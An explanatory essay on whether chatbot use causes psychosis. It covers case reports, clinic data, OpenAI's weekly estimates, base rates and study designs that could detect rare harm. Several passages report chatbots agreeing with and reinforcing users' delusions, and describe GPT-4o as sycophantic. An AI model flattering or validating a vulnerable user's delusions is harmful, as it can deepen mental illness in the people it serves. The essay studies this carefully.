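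Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a larger search by a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 mental health patients seen between December 2022 and April 2026, the team found 28 whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no sign of having used a chatbot. People with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology, so a patient who believes ChatGPT is controlling him may never have used it.

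*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes four roles a chatbot may play: it can trigger new symptoms (a catalyst), strengthen existing ones (an amplifier), help develop a harmful story (a co-author), or be what the delusion is about (an object). At Vanderbilt, researchers judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 64% of the 28 cases and an object in 21%, so it could have been a catalyst for no more than four patients. An amplifier can still do serious harm, since it might strengthen an odd idea until the person needs hospital care.

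Among the chatbot users, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI without using it. Age could explain this difference, since first-episode patients are usually younger and younger people use chatbots more. The difference therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous early in the illness.

### Testing one case

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. They ask whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, went away when the patient stopped taking it, and came back when the patient took it again. They also ask what else could have caused the symptoms. With a chatbot, doctors can also read the conversation. The table applies these tests to Pierre's patient.

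| Test | Evidence that the chatbot contributed | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Her belief grew stronger during a night of chatting, hours before she entered hospital | She was already short of sleep, and was looking for an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find" |
| Content of the chats | The replies increasingly supported her belief, including "You're not crazy" | Some replies warned that ChatGPT could never replace her brother, and she had asked it to use "magical realism energy" |
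| Improvement after stopping | Her delusions went away in hospital, and she left after seven days | She also took antipsychotics and stopped taking a prescription stimulant |
| Return after resuming | She relapsed after going back to long conversations with ChatGPT | She was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep from air travel |
| Other causes | She had no earlier psychosis or mania | She had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking |

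The content of the chat logs is the best evidence that the chatbot contributed to her delusions. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that it helped the delusions form, unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages. But we can infer very little from her improvement and relapse, because her sleep, medication and chatbot use all changed at about the same time. ChatGPT also did little to encourage the second set of delusions. She had been moved automatically to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and she became ill anyway. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this fits a coincidence better than a cause.

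Sleep loss is a rival explanation that is especially hard to separate from the chatbot's effect. Brás, Costa and colleagues (2022) note in *ONLY IN DREAMS* that it can produce delusions and hallucinations even in healthy people. The patient's work caused her first long stretch without sleep, but she spent the next night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake, the chatbot harmed her by causing part of her sleep loss.

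ChatGPT therefore plausibly shaped her beliefs and made her more certain of them, but it's much less clear that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that ChatGPT was unlikely to be the only cause.

Munkholm's case is more persuasive in one respect, because the patient had no drug use or earlier illness that could explain the episode. But a first manic episode can begin in someone's twenties without any obvious trigger, and early mania could itself have led him to use ChatGPT more intensely. Another episode while he isn't using a chatbot would make bipolar disorder look like a better explanation, whereas staying well for years would somewhat strengthen the case against ChatGPT.

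### How many cases would occur by coincidence?

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 adults a year (interval 22.0 to 31.7). The round figure of 30 is slightly high but within that range. Among a billion chatbot users, roughly 270,000 to 300,000 would therefore develop psychosis for the first time each year, even if chatbots had no effect.

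The figure of 300,000 is only approximate, because most of the studies were European and rates vary widely. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, found about 6 new cases per 100,000 a year in Santiago, Spain, and 61 in southeast London. Among men aged 18 to 24, the rate was also 61, nearly three times the overall rate of 21. Since young adults are especially likely to use chatbots, the estimate could easily be too low.

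About half of American chatbot users use one every day. If that were true everywhere, around 150,000 people a year would be daily users when they first became psychotic, and a newspaper that reported one case a day would cover only 365 of them.

Disturbing transcripts don't rule out coincidence. A chatbot that tends to agree with everyone will agree with most deluded users, including those who would have become just as ill without it. So we would expect many transcripts like the ones in the case reports even if the agreement didn't make anyone more ill.

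Early psychosis may also lead people to use chatbots more. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that people in this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. In the 17-area study, half of the patients had symptoms for more than eight weeks before first seeing mental health services. Munkholm's patient also became ill over eight weeks of heavy use. Weeks of intense chatting before a diagnosis may therefore be a result of the illness.

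### What OpenAI's weekly estimates mean

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious problems in a given week. Shah and Morrin calculate that the share with signs of psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The table applies the same user total to OpenAI's other estimates.

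| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If these shares still held among 1.2 billion users, 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods and users changed.

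The figures measure prevalence, the share of people who have a problem at a given time. They don't show how many people have the problem because of ChatGPT. A crisis hotline would find signs of suicidal planning among a far larger share of its callers, but that wouldn't show that calling the hotline made them suicidal.

A rough calculation shows how large the background could be. If rates are stable and a condition is rare,

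$$\text{prevalence} \approx \text{new cases per year} \times \text{average duration in years}$$

There are 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, so if symptoms lasted an average of 2.6 years, prevalence would be about 70 per 100,000, which matches OpenAI's 0.07%. Many people with schizophrenia have symptoms on and off for much longer, though they may not reveal them to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible both with ChatGPT having no effect and with it having caused tens of thousands of the cases.

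The count is also uncertain because OpenAI uses software to find the conversations, and most of the people it flags could be false alarms. If 20 in every 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software found 16 of them but wrongly flagged 50 other people, the estimate would be about 0.07%. The estimate would be the same if 140 in every 100,000 showed signs and the software found half of them with no false alarms. The true number could therefore be less than a third of the estimate or double it. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but its announcement gives no error rates that would let readers correct the estimates.

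OpenAI published the estimates while announcing that ChatGPT had become safer. In an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. The test scored the replies but didn't measure whether users fared any better. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so it isn't always obvious what a good reply is.

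### Why a trial would miss it

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people, and counting severe cases directly doesn't solve the problem in a trial of ordinary size. Suppose researchers assign people to use a chatbot or go without one for a year, and chatbot use doubles the risk of psychosis from 30 to 60 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the number of people they would need in each group is about

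$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0009}{0.0003^2} \approx 78{,}000$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two risks. Even then, they would expect only about 23 cases in one group and 47 in the other. At the background rate, there was only about a 5% chance that even one of the 2,028 people in Kirk's four-week trial would develop psychosis during it. That trial was large enough to study mild signs of dependency, but it could say almost nothing about psychosis.

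Smaller increases would be even harder to find. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, they would cause about 30,000 extra cases a year among a billion users, but a trial would need around 5.5 million people in each group to detect the increase.

Researchers would need far fewer people if they studied those at high risk. If 10% of a group would normally become psychotic within a year, about 200 people in each arm would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. It would be unethical to assign such people to heavier chatbot use, but researchers could randomly offer some of them help with cutting down. The hospital care plan for Shah and Morrin's patient banned ChatGPT, and doctors could test such bans in the same way. If patients benefited, we would know that limiting chatbots helps people who are already vulnerable, but not how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

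### Starting from the harm

A case-control study avoids waiting for rare events by starting with people who are already ill. Researchers would find patients with a first episode of psychosis, choose similar people without psychosis, and compare how heavily each group had used chatbots beforehand. If 20% of the comparison group had been heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 33% of the patients would have been heavy users. Researchers could probably detect that difference with about 170 people in each group. Central Denmark alone probably has around 200 new adult cases of psychosis a year.

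The main difficulty in a case-control study is measuring past chatbot use fairly. Patients and families looking for an explanation may remember more use than other people, so researchers should use account records wherever they can. They should also exclude the months just before diagnosis, when early symptoms could have increased use. Excluding only the last month wouldn't be enough, because a quarter of the patients in the 17-area study had been ill for more than 35 weeks before getting help. If heavy users were already lonelier or took more drugs, a case-control study would also have the same selection problem as any survey.

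Linked health records could cover many more people. A study of about 157,000 consenting users would be as large as the trial in the earlier calculation, and would need only about 0.01% of ChatGPT's users. Researchers could link each person's usage to hospital diagnoses and compare people who used different chatbots in the same months. That comparison could help explain why 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. At a steady rate, about 16 cases would have appeared after that date. GPT-4o might account for the excess, but ChatGPT was also gaining users and doctors were becoming more aware of the problem.

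Researchers could also compare different periods in the same person's life, such as how much patients used a chatbot in the week before a relapse and in an ordinary week a few months earlier. If 30 patients were heavy users only in the week before the relapse and 10 were heavy users only in the ordinary week, the odds of relapse would appear to be three times as high after heavy use. Patients who used it heavily in both weeks, or in neither, would not affect the estimate. This comparison removes the influence of family history and other lasting traits, but not of anything that changed between the two weeks. It is also especially open to reverse causation, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night typing. Sleep records from phones or watches could show whether the sleeplessness or the chatting came first.

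Researchers can also test chatbots without putting anyone at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional ideas. The study was the only one of the review's seven articles on AI psychosis that wasn't purely conceptual. The chatbots differed in how far they reinforced the delusions, and they did worse when the users only hinted at their delusions. Such tests can show which chatbots respond badly, but not how often a bad response makes a real person ill.

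### Why registries need careful entries

In October 2025, a team writing in Psychiatric Times knew of no systematic monitoring of harms from chatbots. A registry could collect reports from doctors, patients and families, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Each entry should record the chatbot and its version, when use and symptoms began, sleep, drugs, earlier illness, and what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. Patients could choose to attach their conversations.

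Like the stories that the AI Psychological Research Coalition collects, these reports couldn't show how common the harm is. They would be more useful for noticing a new kind of harm or a sudden rise in reports after a company updates its model. A rise would still need checking, because a widely read news story could prompt people to report older cases.

An error in an existing monitor shows why someone with clinical training should review the entries. The OECD's entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and an explanation stating that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening mental health and suicides. Østergaard's team did not claim this, so it would be wrong to count the entry as a confirmed case of harm.

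### Harm that chatbots may prevent

Chatbots might also prevent some crises. Among the Danish patients, 32 used them in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, compared with 38 who may have been harmed. Psychologists also report that patients feel supported or validated by chatbots, according to Health Populi. As with the evidence of harm, nobody knows how these patients would have done without chatbots. Validation may comfort someone who is ashamed, but it may also strengthen delusions.

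Prevented harm is even harder to document than harm that occurs. Suppose 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning talk to ChatGPT in a week, and the conversations prevent an attempt by one in 1,000 of them and cause an attempt by one in 2,000. At these invented rates, the conversations would prevent 1,200 attempts and cause 600. The 600 might lead to lawsuits and case reports, but the prevented attempts would leave no event to report, and even people who credited the chatbot would be guessing. If the rates were reversed, the conversations would do more harm than good, but the public evidence would not look very different.

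A trial wouldn't easily settle the matter. To detect a fall in risk from 30 to 15 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group, twice as many as they would need to detect a rise from 30 to 60. Trials of treatment chatbots have shown reductions in symptoms, but they enrolled far too few people to show that chatbots prevent suicides.

Even a large net benefit wouldn't justify avoidable harm. For someone in crisis, the relevant alternative may be a more careful chatbot, which could keep most of the benefit. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI could therefore improve the replies without withdrawing the chatbot from people who find it helpful.
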